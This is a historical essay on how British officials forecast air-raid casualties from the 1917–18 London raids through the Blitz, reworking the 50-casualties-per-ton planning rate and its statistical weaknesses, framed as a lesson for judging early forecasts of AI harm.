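# Air-raid casualty forecasts, the Blitz, and how far to trust early forecasts of harm from AI

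## The air raids of 1917–18 and how casualties per ton are counted

Between the two world wars, British officials tried to estimate how many people enemy bombers would kill and injure in another war. They multiplied the weight of bombs they expected by a number of casualties (people killed or injured) per ton, which they took from a few German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The two daylight raids caused 121 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff, the planning staff of the Royal Air Force, proposed a planning rate of 50, and for most of the next fifteen years government departments used it to estimate how many hospital beds and coffins the country would need. During the Blitz, the main German bombing of British cities between September 1940 and May 1941, London and other large cities suffered 15 to 20 casualties per ton. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of wartime social policy,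 gives this range in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of his *Problems of Social Policy* (1950).

Researchers and officials now publish forecasts of the harm people could do with artificial intelligence, many of them made before any comparable incident or just after the first few. Comparing them with the British forecast of air-raid casualties, which events eventually tested, can help show how far to trust them and whether they repeat its mistakes.

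### The German raids on London

Germany bombed Britain for most of the First World War. Ian Castle calls this the first sustained strategic bombing campaign in history in *London, Bombing of* (1914-1918-online, 2016). Germany used airships at first, but by the autumn of 1916 British pilots had ammunition that could ignite their hydrogen, and the German army turned to aeroplanes. It formed a squadron under Captain Ernst Brandenburg and equipped it with the Gotha, a bomber that could reach London from airfields around Ghent in Belgium.

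On 25 May 1917, cloud kept the squadron away from London on its first attempt, so the crews bombed the Kent coast instead. In Folkestone, which had received no warning, bombs hit a street full of people shopping for the Whitsun holiday. H. A. Jones's official history, *The War in the Air*, put the day's casualties at 95 killed and 195 injured. Eleven days later the Gothas attacked Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. Most of the 27 or so bombs landed on the beach or waste ground, and two soldiers died.

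The first daylight raid on London came on 13 June 1917. Twenty Gotha bombers set out, and fourteen reached London shortly after 11:30 a.m. In two minutes, 72 bombs fell within a mile of Liverpool Street station, on the edge of the City, London's business district. The raid killed 162 people and injured 432, more than any other air raid on Britain in that war. Some accounts put the injured at 426, and Castle gives both numbers in *13 June 1917*, his reconstruction of the day.

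The weight of the bombs explains little of this. The Gothas arrived when offices, warehouses and schools were full, and they bombed in clear air with almost no interference. Jones counts 92 British pilots who took off, most of whom never saw the enemy. The public had no warning either, because ministers had refused to introduce air-raid warnings, partly for fear that people would panic or come out to watch, as the RAF Museum's *The Few and the First Battle of Britain* recounts. People came out anyway. Jones describes Londoners standing at their doors and in the streets, looking up at what they took to be British aircraft. A police return that he cites gives a rough measure of the harm this did. The raid killed 59 people and injured 95 inside the City, and more than two in five of them (25 of the dead and 41 of the injured) had been in the street. Jill Stewart (2021), in *The Gotha Air Raid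 on London, 13 June 1917*, tells of factory workers who rushed outside when they heard the engines. A constable, Alfred Smith, forced them back in moments before a bomb killed him.

The day's casualty total, and any rate worked out from it, also depended partly on luck, including which fuses worked. One bomb in Fenchurch Street killed 19 people. Another, weighing 50 kilograms, went through the roof and floors of a school in Poplar and exploded in a room with 64 infants, killing 18 children. A third, of similar weight, passed through all five floors of a school in City Road and failed to explode.

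On 7 July the squadron returned with 22 Gothas, carrying lighter loads so that they could fly higher and faster. Castle's *4 July 1917*, which also covers this raid, gives 57 killed and 193 injured. That total is well under half the June figure, although more aircraft took part. The lighter loads may explain some of the difference. British anti-aircraft shells falling back on the city caused 10 of the deaths and injured 55 other people. So the two raids behind the figure of 121 casualties per ton were quite different.

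Public anger after July led to air-raid warnings, a single command for London's defences and, in April 1918, the Royal Air Force. The Germans lost too many Gothas over the summer to keep flying by day, so in September 1917 they switched to night raids, and a much bigger aeroplane, the Giant, soon joined them. By then Londoners had begun to take cover. Edgar Jones (2015) writes in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* that 86 Underground stations were open as shelters by that autumn, and that nearly 300,000 people used them at the peak.

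Taking cover did not always save people. On 28 January 1918 a bomb broke into the basement of a printing works in Long Acre, where people had gone to shelter, and killed 38 of them. In March a Giant dropped a single 1,000-kilogram bomb on Warrington Crescent in Maida Vale, destroying four houses, killing 12 people and injuring 33. The last and largest raid came on the night of 19 May 1918, when 43 bombers set out.

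Aeroplanes raided London 18 times in all, twice by day and 16 times by night. About 128 aeroplanes reached the metropolitan area, according to Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Attack*, while H. A. Jones counts 116 over the smaller County of London. British planners had little other evidence about aeroplane attacks on a large city.

### What a casualty rate measures

A casualty rate is the number of casualties divided by the tons of bombs dropped on a stated area over a stated period. The Warrington Crescent bomb weighed about a ton and caused 45 casualties, so its rate was 45 per ton. When the Gothas attacked Felixstowe on 4 July 1917, nine bombs fell on Trimley Marshes and caused no human casualties, so the rate for the marshes was zero. A campaign's rate averages both kinds of bomb, so it depends on where the person counting draws the boundary.

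Titmuss gives 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, from about 300 tons of bombs dropped on the whole country over the whole war, or 16 casualties per ton. H. A. Jones counts airships and aeroplanes separately, and his figures give very different casualties per ton for the two.

| Raids on Britain, 1914–18 | Tons | Killed | Injured | Casualties per ton | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raids | about 300 | 1,413 | 3,407 | 16 | *The Expected Attack* |
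| Airships | about 196 | 557 | 1,358 | 10 | Jones |
| Aeroplanes | about 74 | 857 | 2,058 | 39 | Jones |

The casualties in the table agree almost exactly. The tonnages do not: Jones's two figures add up to 270, which would raise the national rate from 16 to 18, and a 1925 review, *Story of the Air Raids*, quotes some 280 tons from a book by Captain Joseph Morris. This is the weaker half of the fraction. The authorities could count the dead and most of the injured, but a bomb that fell in a field or in the sea might leave no trace in British records, and every bomb missed in this way pushes the rate up. Jones learned from German records that the airships had often dropped 30 or 40 percent more bombs than the British had traced. If that held for all the airship raids, their rate would fall from about 10 to about 7. (The unit matters a little as well. A long ton is 12 percent heavier than a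 short ton, and a metric ton lies close to the long one.)

Population density probably matters most. Titmuss had good figures from the London region for the first five months of 1941. A ton of bombs caused 2.9 casualties where fewer than five people lived on each acre, and about 20, seven times as many, where more than forty did. Density is also a reason not to make too much of the match between the national rate of 16 in the first war and the 15 to 20 of the Blitz, because the earlier figure covers bombs on both cities and open country, and the later one covers only large cities.

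Casualties per ton also depend on the time of day. By day people crowd into factories and offices or are out on the street, while at night they are spread across houses and shelters. The Ministry of Home Security found that day raids between 1940 and 1943 caused roughly 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids. In 1917–18 the gap looked far wider, at 121 per ton by day against 52 by night in the Air Staff's calculation. But with only two day raids, nobody could have told how much of that gap came from daylight and how much from chance.

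The casualty figures also depend on who is counted. Brett Holman, a historian of air war, notes in Airminded's *Counting corpses* that the War Office statistics for the first war include servicemen as well as civilians. On the day of the Folkestone raid, 110 of the 290 casualties were Canadian soldiers in or near a camp outside the town. The London figures include people hit by British shells. They also include 28 people killed or hurt in a rush for a shelter in the East End, as Titmuss reports in another chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. There is a case for counting these people, because a future raid would also bring falling shells and frightened crowds, but a better warning system or a wider staircase would change the numbers even if the bombing were the same.

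Minor injuries are even harder to count. Titmuss's total of 295,000 civilian casualties for the Second World War leaves out perhaps 50,000 people with trivial injuries, who mostly treated themselves or saw their own doctor. Counting them would raise the total by about a sixth. Even the official counts for that war differ. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* explains that one left out the police and the fire service while another included seamen.

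### The forecast and the people who made it

To turn a casualty rate into a forecast, officials needed two more numbers:

casualties = tons per day × days × casualty rate

In 1924 the ARP Committee, the government's committee on air-raid precautions, worked with an estimate that an enemy could drop 100 tons of bombs on London on the first day of a war, 75 on the second and 50 on each day after that. That comes to 1,575 tons over thirty days and, at 50 casualties per ton, 78,750 casualties. This fits the prediction of nearly 80,000 London casualties in the first month that Holman reports in Airminded's *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*. The Air Staff expected a third of all casualties to die, so about 26,000 of these would have been deaths. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Holman rebuilds the much larger forecasts of the late 1930s from the same three quantities (tons per day, number of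 days and casualties per ton).

Anyone can use the formula, but an error in any of its three numbers changes the forecast by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. If each number is double its correct value, the forecast is eight times too high.

Titmuss's more basic objection was that the rate cannot stay fixed while the other two numbers grow. Under thousands of tons of bombs a day, people would leave London, die, or go to hospitals elsewhere. Those who remained would live further apart, so each additional ton would cause fewer casualties. A rate taken from scattered raids on a full city could not stay accurate through weeks of heavy bombing, even if it was right on the first morning.

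Three official bodies were behind these numbers. The oldest was the Committee of Imperial Defence, formed early in the twentieth century, in which ministers, officers and civil servants studied national defence in peacetime. Basil Collier describes it in *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of his official history *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957). Its Air Raid Precautions Sub-Committee, or ARP Committee, was set up in 1924 because, Edgar Jones writes, the government was concerned at how many people had sheltered in the Underground during the first war. The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence*, the catalogue entry for its papers, lists bombing tests, injuries, debris, evacuation and shelters among its subjects. In 1929 the government split the ARP Committee into two, with ministers handling policy and officials handling organisation.

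The Air Staff was part of the Air Ministry. In the early 1920s it worked under Hugh Trenchard, who had commanded Britain's long-range bombers in 1918, and it held that the best defence against bombers was a bomber force. In 1922 the government transferred the leading role in air defence from the War Office to the Air Ministry and approved a home air force of fourteen bomber squadrons and nine fighter squadrons. From then on, the same people estimated the danger from the air and asked for aircraft to meet it. This gave them a reason to prefer high figures, though it does not show that they inflated any.

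Hardly anyone outside the Air Staff could check its forecasts. Titmuss lists four estimates that a forecast required: the casualties per ton, the strength of the enemy's air force, the strength of British defences, and the rate at which the enemy could build aircraft. The Air Staff made the first three, although the Home Office later helped estimate the casualty rate, and in the 1930s a separate Industrial Intelligence Centre made the fourth. The Ministry of Health, which had to find the hospital beds, could not dispute the Air Staff's figures and had to plan with them.

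## 1924: how 121 and 52 casualties per ton became a planning rate of 50

The Air Staff gave its casualty figures to the ARP Committee in a paper of 29 May 1924, which Titmuss's book lists under *References to Unpublished Sources* as A.R.P.5, Appendix A. The Air Staff had calculated rates for London of 121 casualties per ton for the two day raids and 52 for the sixteen night raids. On this basis, according to *The Expected Attack*, it thought it "fair to assume" 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas such as London, with one third killed and two thirds injured.

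The planning rate of 50 was the night figure of 52, rounded down. Planners never used the 121 as a multiplier. Titmuss explains where the 50 came from in a long footnote to *The Expected Consequences*, and that footnote is also the best surviving criticism of the calculation.

The choice of the night figure is surprising, because the bomb tonnage estimate made for the committee that same month assigned three quarters of the bombs to day raids. Weighting the two rates in that proportion would have given 104 casualties per ton. Pooling all eighteen raids, with the bomb weights that H. A. Jones later published, gives about 61. The Air Staff had an interest in high figures, but it chose the lower of its two London rates. Perhaps it thought that people would not again be caught in crowded streets without warning, as they were in June 1917.

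The Air Staff was less cautious about deaths, assuming that a third of casualties would die. In the night raids 270 of the 1,088 casualties died, or one in four, and the share in the day raids was much the same. Over the whole country it was 29 percent, according to totals that an Air Ministry spokesman had given the House of Commons that February (Hansard, *Air Defence*). For the first month of bombing, the Air Staff's share implied about 26,000 deaths in London, while the share from the night raids would have implied fewer than 20,000.

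### Reworking the night figure

The calculation itself was a single division:

(270 killed + 818 injured) ÷ 21 tons = 51.8 casualties per ton

The estimated weight of the bombs was probably too low. H. A. Jones's 1935 volume on the raids gives about 24.5 tons for the same sixteen, which lowers the rate to 44 casualties per ton (Titmuss rounds it up to 45). Other official figures of the period were also low. In 1922 Lord Balfour, presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, recalled that the worst German raid had dropped only three tons on London. Jones gives 3.9 tons for the deadliest raid and 5.4 for the heaviest.

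The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 killed or hurt in the rush for a shelter in the East End. Without these 158 people the rate falls to 38. People hurt in these ways need hospital beds too, but it makes little sense to assume their number rises in proportion to the tonnage of bombs, because the number of shells that fall on a city depends on how many guns fire and for how long. Shells caused 20 of London's 588 casualties on 13 June 1917 and 65 of 244 on 7 July, when the Germans dropped fewer bombs.

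Titmuss also objected that two raids, in which seventeen aeroplanes dropped 7.5 tons, caused over 40 percent of the casualties. His description fits the raids of 28 January and 19 May 1918 in Jones's tables. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the same two raids dropped about 30 percent of the bombs. The May raid caused 220 casualties because it was large. It dropped 5.4 tons, so its rate was 41 casualties per ton, slightly below the average for the sixteen raids.

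The January raid was the exception, with 224 casualties from only 2.1 tons. More than half of them came from the bomb on the Odhams printing works in Long Acre, which killed 38 people and injured 85. Historic England's *First Blitz* gives the bomb's weight as 300 kilograms and describes the building as an official air-raid shelter. The rush for the East End shelter happened on the same night. Apart from these two disasters, the raid caused 73 casualties, about 35 per ton. The Odhams bomb alone accounts for 11 percent of all casualties in the sixteen night raids, or 5 of the 44 casualties per ton.

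| Night raids on London, 1917–18 | Casualties | Tons | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Air Staff calculated it | 1,088 | 21 | 52 |
| With the official history's tonnage | 1,088 | 24.5 | 44 |
| Also without shells and the shelter rush | 930 | 24.5 | 38 |
| Also without the Odhams bomb | 807 | 24.5 | 33 |

The last row shows how much the casualty rate depended on where one bomb fell. It is not a correction, because the Odhams bomb was German and its victims belong in the total. For the tonnage the ARP Committee expected in the first month of a war, the difference between 50 and 38 casualties per ton comes to almost 19,000 people.

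### Whether a misprint produced the 121

Titmuss found two mistakes in the Air Staff's report. It gave the sum of 270 and 818 as 1,098 instead of 1,088, but either total divided by 21 rounds to 52. It also gave 532 injured instead of 432, the number injured on 13 June 1917, which could have inflated the day rate by adding 100 casualties.

Jones's tables make it possible to test this. The two daytime raids caused 588 and 244 casualties in London. Six more people were killed or hurt in Margate on 7 July. The bombs that fell on London weighed 15,369 pounds in total, or 6.86 long tons.

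832 casualties ÷ 6.86 tons = 121

The correct casualty count therefore gives the Air Staff's figure of 121 per ton. An extra hundred injured would raise it to 136 for the same weight of bombs, so the error probably did not affect the Air Staff's calculation.

Titmuss writes that the Air Staff used the wrong number in calculating "various ratios", but he doesn't name them, so the day rate of 121 may still include the mistake. A short ton is lighter than a long ton by almost exactly enough to hide it, because 932 casualties divided by 7.68 short tons also makes 121. If the Air Staff did count the extra hundred casualties, the corrected day rate is 108. But Titmuss's 24.5 tons for the night raids are long tons, the usual British unit, and the Air Staff most likely used them too. The planning rate would have been 50 either way, because it came from the night raids.

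### How much sixteen raids can tell

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the rate rests on very few raids, and they differed enormously, as Jones's figures for London show.

| Raid on London | Tons | Casualties | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 1917 | 0.06 | 3 | 51 |
| 13 June 1917 (day) | 3.92 | 588 | 150 |
| 7 July 1917 (day) | 2.95 | 244 | 83 |
| 4 September 1917 | 1.57 | 72 | 46 |
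| 24 September 1917 | 0.68 | 63 | 92 |
| 25 September 1917 | 0.41 | 31 | 76 |
| 29 September 1917 | 0.88 | 99 | 113 |
| 30 September 1917 | 1.28 | 34 | 27 |
| 1 October 1917 | 1.15 | 52 | 45 |
| 31 October 1917 | 1.30 | 28 | 22 |
| 6 December 1917 | 1.72 | 18 | 10 |
| 18 December 1917 | 1.96 | 92 | 47 |
| 28 January 1918 | 2.08 | 224 | 108 |
| 29 January 1918 | 1.77 | 20 | 11 |
| 16 February 1918 | 1.48 | 18 | 12 |
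| 17 February 1918 | 0.90 | 53 | 59 |
| 7 March 1918 | 1.97 | 62 | 31 |
| 19 May 1918 | 5.41 | 220 | 41 |

Even the count of sixteen night raids overstates the evidence. A single Albatros, a small two-seat aeroplane, made the first raid, and its crew seem to have flown without permission. Castle's *5 April 1917* describes six small bombs scattered across north London, one of which killed a man in his flat. Five other raids fell within eight days around the full moon at the end of September 1917. Raids so close together share much the same weather, defences and level of public alarm, so a forecaster can learn less from them than from five raids spread over a year.

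The rates for the night raids range from 10 to 113 casualties per ton. Such variation is to be expected when a few bombs cause most of the casualties. On 13 June 1917, 118 bombs fell on London, and the one that hit the school in Poplar caused 52 casualties, almost a tenth of all those caused by bombs that day. If the bomb that passed through the City Road school had exploded and also caused 52 casualties, the daytime rate would have been about 129 instead of 121.

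The night average of 44 casualties per ton comes from sixteen raids, and we can roughly estimate its uncertainty by treating them as a random sample of many similar raids. The number of casualties in each raid typically differed by about 48 from the number expected at the average rate. These differences partly cancel out over sixteen raids, leaving a standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, of about 8 casualties per ton. The 90 percent interval, which has about nine chances in ten of containing the true average, therefore runs from about 31 to 58 casualties per ton. Using the Air Staff's lower tonnage would raise both ends by about a sixth.

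So 50 and 35 casualties per ton were both defensible estimates from the night raids. The same method is useless for the two day raids, because it gives an interval from below zero to more than 300.

Even the interval for the night raids is probably too narrow, because the sample provides little information about rare disasters. One bomb in sixteen raids hit a crowded shelter like Odhams, and nobody could tell from that whether to expect such a hit once in ten raids or once in fifty. The interval also covers only chance variation among raids like those of 1917–18. The Blitz rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton is far below the interval, and chance in a small sample is a poor explanation for the difference between 50 and 15, though it could explain the difference between 50 and 35.

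### Why milder raids followed the worst ones

Three raids in the table caused more than 100 casualties per ton, and the rate fell in the raid after each. It fell from 150 on 13 June 1917 to 83 in the next raid, from 113 on 29 September to 27 the following night, and from 108 on 28 January 1918 to 11 within a day. The rate also rose from 10 to 47 between the two December raids, and from 12 to 59 from one night to the next in February.

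Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The result of a raid depends partly on lasting conditions, such as the size of the bombs and the density of the city, and partly on chance. In an exceptionally deadly raid, both have usually raised the number of casualties. Only the conditions carry over to the next raid, so its result is usually closer to the average. London's defences hardly changed between 28 and 29 January, but no bomb hit a packed shelter on the 29th.

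This matters for any forecast made from the first uses of a weapon, because people tend to start counting after a shocking attack. The raid on Shoeburyness, which mostly hit the beach, caused little alarm. The raid on London eight days later prompted a War Cabinet meeting and a decision to double the air services. A forecaster who starts with the event that caused the alarm has picked it for being extreme, and should expect the next few to be milder even if nobody responds to the threat.

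Holman gives an example of naval bombardment in Airminded's *Counting corpses*. In December 1914 German warships shelled Scarborough, Hartlepool and Whitby, killing 137 people and wounding 592. Air raids didn't cause as many casualties in any single month of the war. But no other bombardment from the sea caused nearly as many either, and a "casualties per shell" rate taken from that one morning would have been badly wrong for the rest of the war.

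Behavior changed after June 1917 as well as luck. Londoners learned to take cover, and the government began to warn them of raids. Edgar Jones quotes a woman in west London who wrote to her brother that October that she had stopped being nervous and now worried only until the children were safe downstairs. Regression to the mean and adaptation both bring the rate down after a first disaster, and two day raids are too few to separate their effects. The night raids give some reason for caution about adaptation. The ten in 1917 caused 45 casualties per ton and the six in 1918 caused 44, so there was no clear decline once the habit of sheltering had spread, although one more or one fewer hit like the one on Odhams would change that comparison too.

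The Air Staff avoided the worst of this problem by using the night rate instead of basing its forecast on the raid that had frightened people most. Officials were later tempted into basing forecasts on the Barcelona raids of March 1938.

### A fixed rate for a city that empties

Titmuss's objection to a fixed rate was that heavy bombing leaves fewer people under the bombs, and a larger sample would not have answered it. How much this matters depends on how heavy the bombing is.

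The 1924 estimate implied fewer than 80,000 casualties in a month, about one percent of the roughly nine million people in and around London, so deaths and removals to hospital would hardly have reduced the population. Titmuss was thinking of several thousand tons of bombs a day, while the ARP Committee had 50 to 100 in mind. At the committee's level of bombing, his objection depends almost entirely on people leaving the city.

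The planners expected people to leave. In 1931 the first committee on evacuation wanted to prevent what it called "a disorderly general flight". In 1934 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London into the surrounding country. If three or four million of London's nine million people left and casualties fell in proportion, a rate of 50 per ton would drop to about 33 or 28. Yet the planners kept multiplying by 50, without allowing for the people they expected to leave.

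The simple proportion is only a guide. People who leave first may come from the suburbs, where bombs would have hit few of them, and those who stay may crowd together. Sheltering lowered the risk for most Londoners, but it put a great many people in one basement at Odhams, which made the hit there the worst of the night raids on London. The casualty rate for a city under heavy attack might therefore fall on average and still jump on particular nights.

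The ARP Committee knew that more than 100,000 Londoners had responded to bombing by sheltering in the Underground night after night, and some 300,000 at the peak. Edgar Jones adds that perhaps another 500,000 used basements and cellars. The committee took the Underground crowds as a sign of weak nerves, and concluded in 1924 that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than its physical effect. Titmuss wondered whether a nightly trip to the Underground was a sign of panic when the government had barely thought about shelters. It was also a sensible way to avoid being hit. People's willingness to shelter was a reason to expect fewer casualties per ton once the country had proper shelters and warnings.

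The 52 already included some of this, because Londoners were taking cover during most of the night raids. It did not include the effect of planned evacuation or purpose-built shelters, which did not yet exist. The committee was therefore using a rate from a city with improvised protection to decide how much protection to provide, and that rate would be too high if the new protection worked.

### The case for using a number anyway

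Titmuss gives a reasonable defence of the officials who made these estimates. They knew that the figures were speculative, but, as he puts it in *The Expected Attack*, "some quantitative measures had to be given". A ministry needed a number to order hospital beds, and without one from the Air Staff it would have had to invent its own or rely on newspapers and novelists. The Air Staff also limited its claim to densely populated areas. Even with its arithmetic slips, its planning rate of 50 was only about 14 percent above the reworked rate of 44 and 32 percent above the reworked rate of 38. That is a small error for a first estimate of an almost unknown danger, and much smaller than the one the Blitz would reveal.

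The defence is weaker on the claim that the limits of the estimate were clear. The many qualifications Titmuss mentions (the size of the enemy's air force, the location of its bases, the type of bomb, the strength of the defences, possible allies) applied to the estimate of tonnage. The casualty rate had only one qualification, about density, and no range. The Air Staff could have added a sentence saying that single night raids had varied from about 10 to more than 100 casualties per ton, or that one bomb had caused a ninth of the total. Either fact would have helped a hospital planner judge how much to rely on the rate.

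It was also unclear whether 50 was a cautious upper figure or the rate officials expected. Titmuss says officials had a duty to consider the most sombre possibilities, which would make it an upper figure, but "fair to assume" is how people describe what they expect. The difference matters when a department multiplies the rate by a high estimate of tonnage and then by a long stay in hospital, because several cautious assumptions together can describe a war that nobody considers likely.

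In 1924 these faults did little harm, since the committee was only beginning its work and could have replaced the figure when better evidence arrived. But 50 was easy to remember and use, and people passed it on without the reasoning behind it. Titmuss found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it had come from.

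## 1924–1939: the forecasts grow and plans are built on them

Most departments kept using 50 casualties per ton until the war, so their forecasts grew only when the Air Staff expected more bombs or a longer attack. Titmuss gives the Air Staff's successive estimates in *The Expected Attack*. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by 50 casualties per ton.

| Date of estimate | Tons of bombs expected per day | Casualties per day at 50 per ton |
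|---|---|---|
| May 1924 | 100, then 75, then 50 | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| June 1934 | up to 150 | 7,500 |
| January 1937 | 644, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day | 32,200, with perhaps 175,000 on the first day |
| March 1939 | 700 for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

The 1924 estimate was for London alone. Titmuss describes the later estimates more loosely, as covering bombing of British cities, but planners expected London to be the main target throughout.

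The estimates hardly changed for ten years. In 1931 a committee planning the evacuation of London still assumed that 100 tons of bombs would fall on the first day, and plotted where they might land. It concluded that such an attack might close every main-line railway terminus and damage or disable half the important power stations. Then Hitler came to power, and the Air Ministry learned that Germany was secretly building an air force. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, another chapter of Basil Collier's official history, reports that in 1934 the ministry believed Germany planned to have 576 first-line aircraft by October 1935. By the autumn of that year, 1934, it had evidence of a further stage that would bring the total to 1,368 a year after that date. The new German squadrons held 146 aircraft at the end of 1934. The British estimates were therefore forecasts based on German plans, and they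 rose as those plans grew.

### From 2,250 tons to 644

In January 1937 the Air Staff forecast that Germany would have 1,710 bombers in April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons of bombs a day, or about 1.3 tons each. It subtracted a third because it expected Germany to send that share of its bombers against France, which left 1,500 tons. It then allowed for British fighters and anti-aircraft guns, counter-attacks, bad weather, forced landings and other losses, which cut the figure by more than half, to 644 tons a day.

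These were large deductions, and the Air Staff deserves some credit for them. But Titmuss mentions no deduction for bombs that would reach Britain and land in open country, although the planning rate applied only to densely populated areas. By 1939 the Air Ministry believed bomb aimers were accurate enough for a squadron of 27 aircraft to drop 40 tons from 20,000 feet into a square a quarter of a mile wide, or a ton on every acre. Recent experience in Spain gave little support for this. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1938), in *A.R.P.*, a book on air-raid precautions, reported that more than a hundred raids on the town of Sagunto had failed to hit any of its three bridges.

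The forecast of 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day is harder to defend. By the Air Staff's own figures, that was 56 percent more than the whole German bomber force could carry in a day, even before subtracting anything for attacks on France or for losses. Titmuss explains it as a special allowance for the German love of the "Kolossal".

These calculations covered only Germany's capability, so to make a forecast the Air Staff also had to assume how Germany would choose to use its bombers. It assumed that two thirds of them would attack Britain from the start. This was the theory of the knock-out blow, an all-out air attack on London at the beginning of a war, meant to force a surrender within days or weeks. Collier writes that the idea "owed more to speculation than to any evidence" of German plans. The official committee that named Germany as the most likely future enemy in 1934 had found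 no sign that Germany was thinking of attacking Britain.

Collier's chapter *The Opening Phase* lets readers check both parts of the forecast, German capability and German intentions, against German records. In the spring of 1939 the Air Staff credited Germany with 1,650 long-range bombers. Germany had 1,180 when war broke out, so the estimate was 40 percent too high. The assumption about intentions was further from the truth. Nearly half the German air force was in Poland that September, and Collier found no evidence that the German High Command had approved even provisional plans for using the rest against Britain. Hitler's government hoped to make peace with Britain once Poland had fallen. Some weeks later, German air intelligence officers proposed a limited campaign against British ports, but their superiors turned it down.

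It makes sense to plan around capability, because aircraft are easier to count than intentions are to judge, and intentions can change in a few weeks while hospitals and shelters may take years to build. Germany did attack London a year later. But a calculation based on capability gives something close to an upper limit, and officials came to treat it as what they expected to happen. The Air Staff revised its own view a fortnight into the war, after seeing how Germany had attacked Poland, and told the head of Fighter Command to regard aircraft factories as a very probable first target.

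Most people outside government shared the official picture, so few would have corrected it. Brett Holman shows in Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* how closely novels and serious commentary resembled each other. In *Invasion from the Air*, a 1934 novel, eight hundred German aircraft break through to British cities within hours of the declaration of war. Two years earlier the politician Stanley Baldwin had told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Collier thinks this claim was reasonable at the time, because bombers had doubled their speed since 1918 and nobody could detect them early enough for fighters to meet them. By 1939 radar had changed this, giving the defenders 30 to 40 minutes' warning by Holman's estimate, up from about ten. The official estimate of bomb tonnage still rose that year, from 644 to 700.

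This wide agreement was weak evidence for the forecasts, because officials, novelists and politicians were all reasoning from the same few raids and reading one another.

### The forecast of 600,000 deaths

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence considered what it might cost to compensate civilians for deaths and injuries. It assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured, and put the bill at £120 million. Titmuss reports these figures in *The Expected Consequences* without the working behind them, but it is easy to reconstruct:

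600 tons per day × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

The Air Staff assumed that a third of casualties would die, which gives 600,000 deaths. The figure of 600 tons in this reconstruction is an inference, and is probably the January estimate of 644 tons rounded down. Using 644 tons would give 1.93 million casualties.

The forecast came to 900,000 casualties a month, more than eleven times the 1924 forecast for London. It rose because the Air Staff expected a greater tonnage of bombs, not because anyone had learned more about what a bomb does to a city. The rate of 50 casualties per ton came from raids that dropped a ton or two on most nights, but the Air Staff now applied it to hundreds of tons a day.

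Titmuss's objection to a fixed casualty rate is much stronger at this scale. If all the bombs had fallen on London, a fixed rate would mean that one in five of its nine million people were killed or injured. If the rate had instead declined in proportion to the number of unhurt people still in the city, the deaths and injuries alone would have reduced the sixty-day total by about 9 percent. The flight of three or four million people that Churchill had predicted would have reduced it much further.

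Departments worked out what the forecast meant for their own services. In 1938–39 the Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. At 700 tons of bombs a day and 50 casualties per ton, there would be 35,000 casualties a day, about 23,000 of them injured, so each extra day that patients stayed in hospital would require another 23,000 beds.

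The Home Office estimated that coffins for people killed in air raids would take 20 million square feet of seasoned timber a month, at a cost of about £300,000, and considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime instead. These quantities fit the 1937 forecast of 300,000 deaths a month, which works out to about £1 and 67 square feet of timber per coffin. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

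Forecasts of property damage also relied on a figure per ton of bombs. Air raids had caused £14,250 of damage per ton over the whole First World War, but £35,000 per ton in the twelve months to May 1918. A government committee chose the higher figure and concluded that bombing might do £550 million of damage in the first three weeks, about 5 percent of the value of all insured property in Britain. The lower figure would have given about £224 million. There was a case for the higher figure, because the later period included the Gotha raids and left out most of the airship raids. The Cabinet had already decided in April 1937 that it could not offer insurance against air raids, and after seeing the committee's report it would promise only partial compensation, payable after the war. A later committee expected bombing to destroy at least 500,000 houses in the first year and damage another one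 or two million.

### How the planning rate lost its history

The departments making these plans all depended on an estimate that none of them had produced. Titmuss writes that such estimates acquired "almost an inviolability" among the people who had to use them, however much the forecasters doubted them.

Changes in organisation probably made it easier to forget where the casualty rate had come from. The ARP Committee coordinated the planning until 1935, when the Home Office set up an Air Raid Precautions Department, which Titmuss calls "pitifully under-staffed". After the Munich crisis of September 1938, the government handed much of the work back to other departments. An official could inherit the figure of 50 casualties per ton without ever seeing the 1924 paper it came from. Each new estimate of tonnage also produced a new casualty forecast, so the forecasts looked up to date even though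 they still used the 1924 rate.

The Cabinet banned full disclosure of its wartime plans until after Munich, so few statisticians outside government could examine the calculation behind the planning rate. The data it used were public, however. In 1935 H. A. Jones had published the weight of bombs dropped in each raid. The Home Office told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 February 1937*) that 25 raids on the County of London had killed 594 people and injured 1,708. Anyone with Jones's tables could have reworked the rate in an afternoon if they had known that it came from sixteen night raids.

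### Barcelona

The Spanish Civil War gave British officials their first evidence in twenty years about the bombing of a large city. Between the night of 16 March and the afternoon of 18 March 1938, German and Italian aircraft based on Majorca raided Barcelona thirteen times. According to the reports that reached the Home Office, 42 tons of bombs caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths.

At the end of 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department used these figures to replace the rate of 50 casualties per ton with one of 72. A thousand deaths from 42 tons comes to about 24 per ton. The department had no breakdown of the injured, so it assumed that half had serious injuries and half slight ones, which added 24 of each per ton. It also assumed that 36 of the 48 injured would need hospital treatment. It used this formula to decide how many first-aid posts, first-aid parties and rescue parties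 the country needed.

About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war. They covered 730 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona and showed 3.5 people killed and 13.7 injured per ton, a total of 17.2 casualties. This was less than a quarter of the department's rate, and the department's rate for deaths alone was almost seven times the Barcelona figure.

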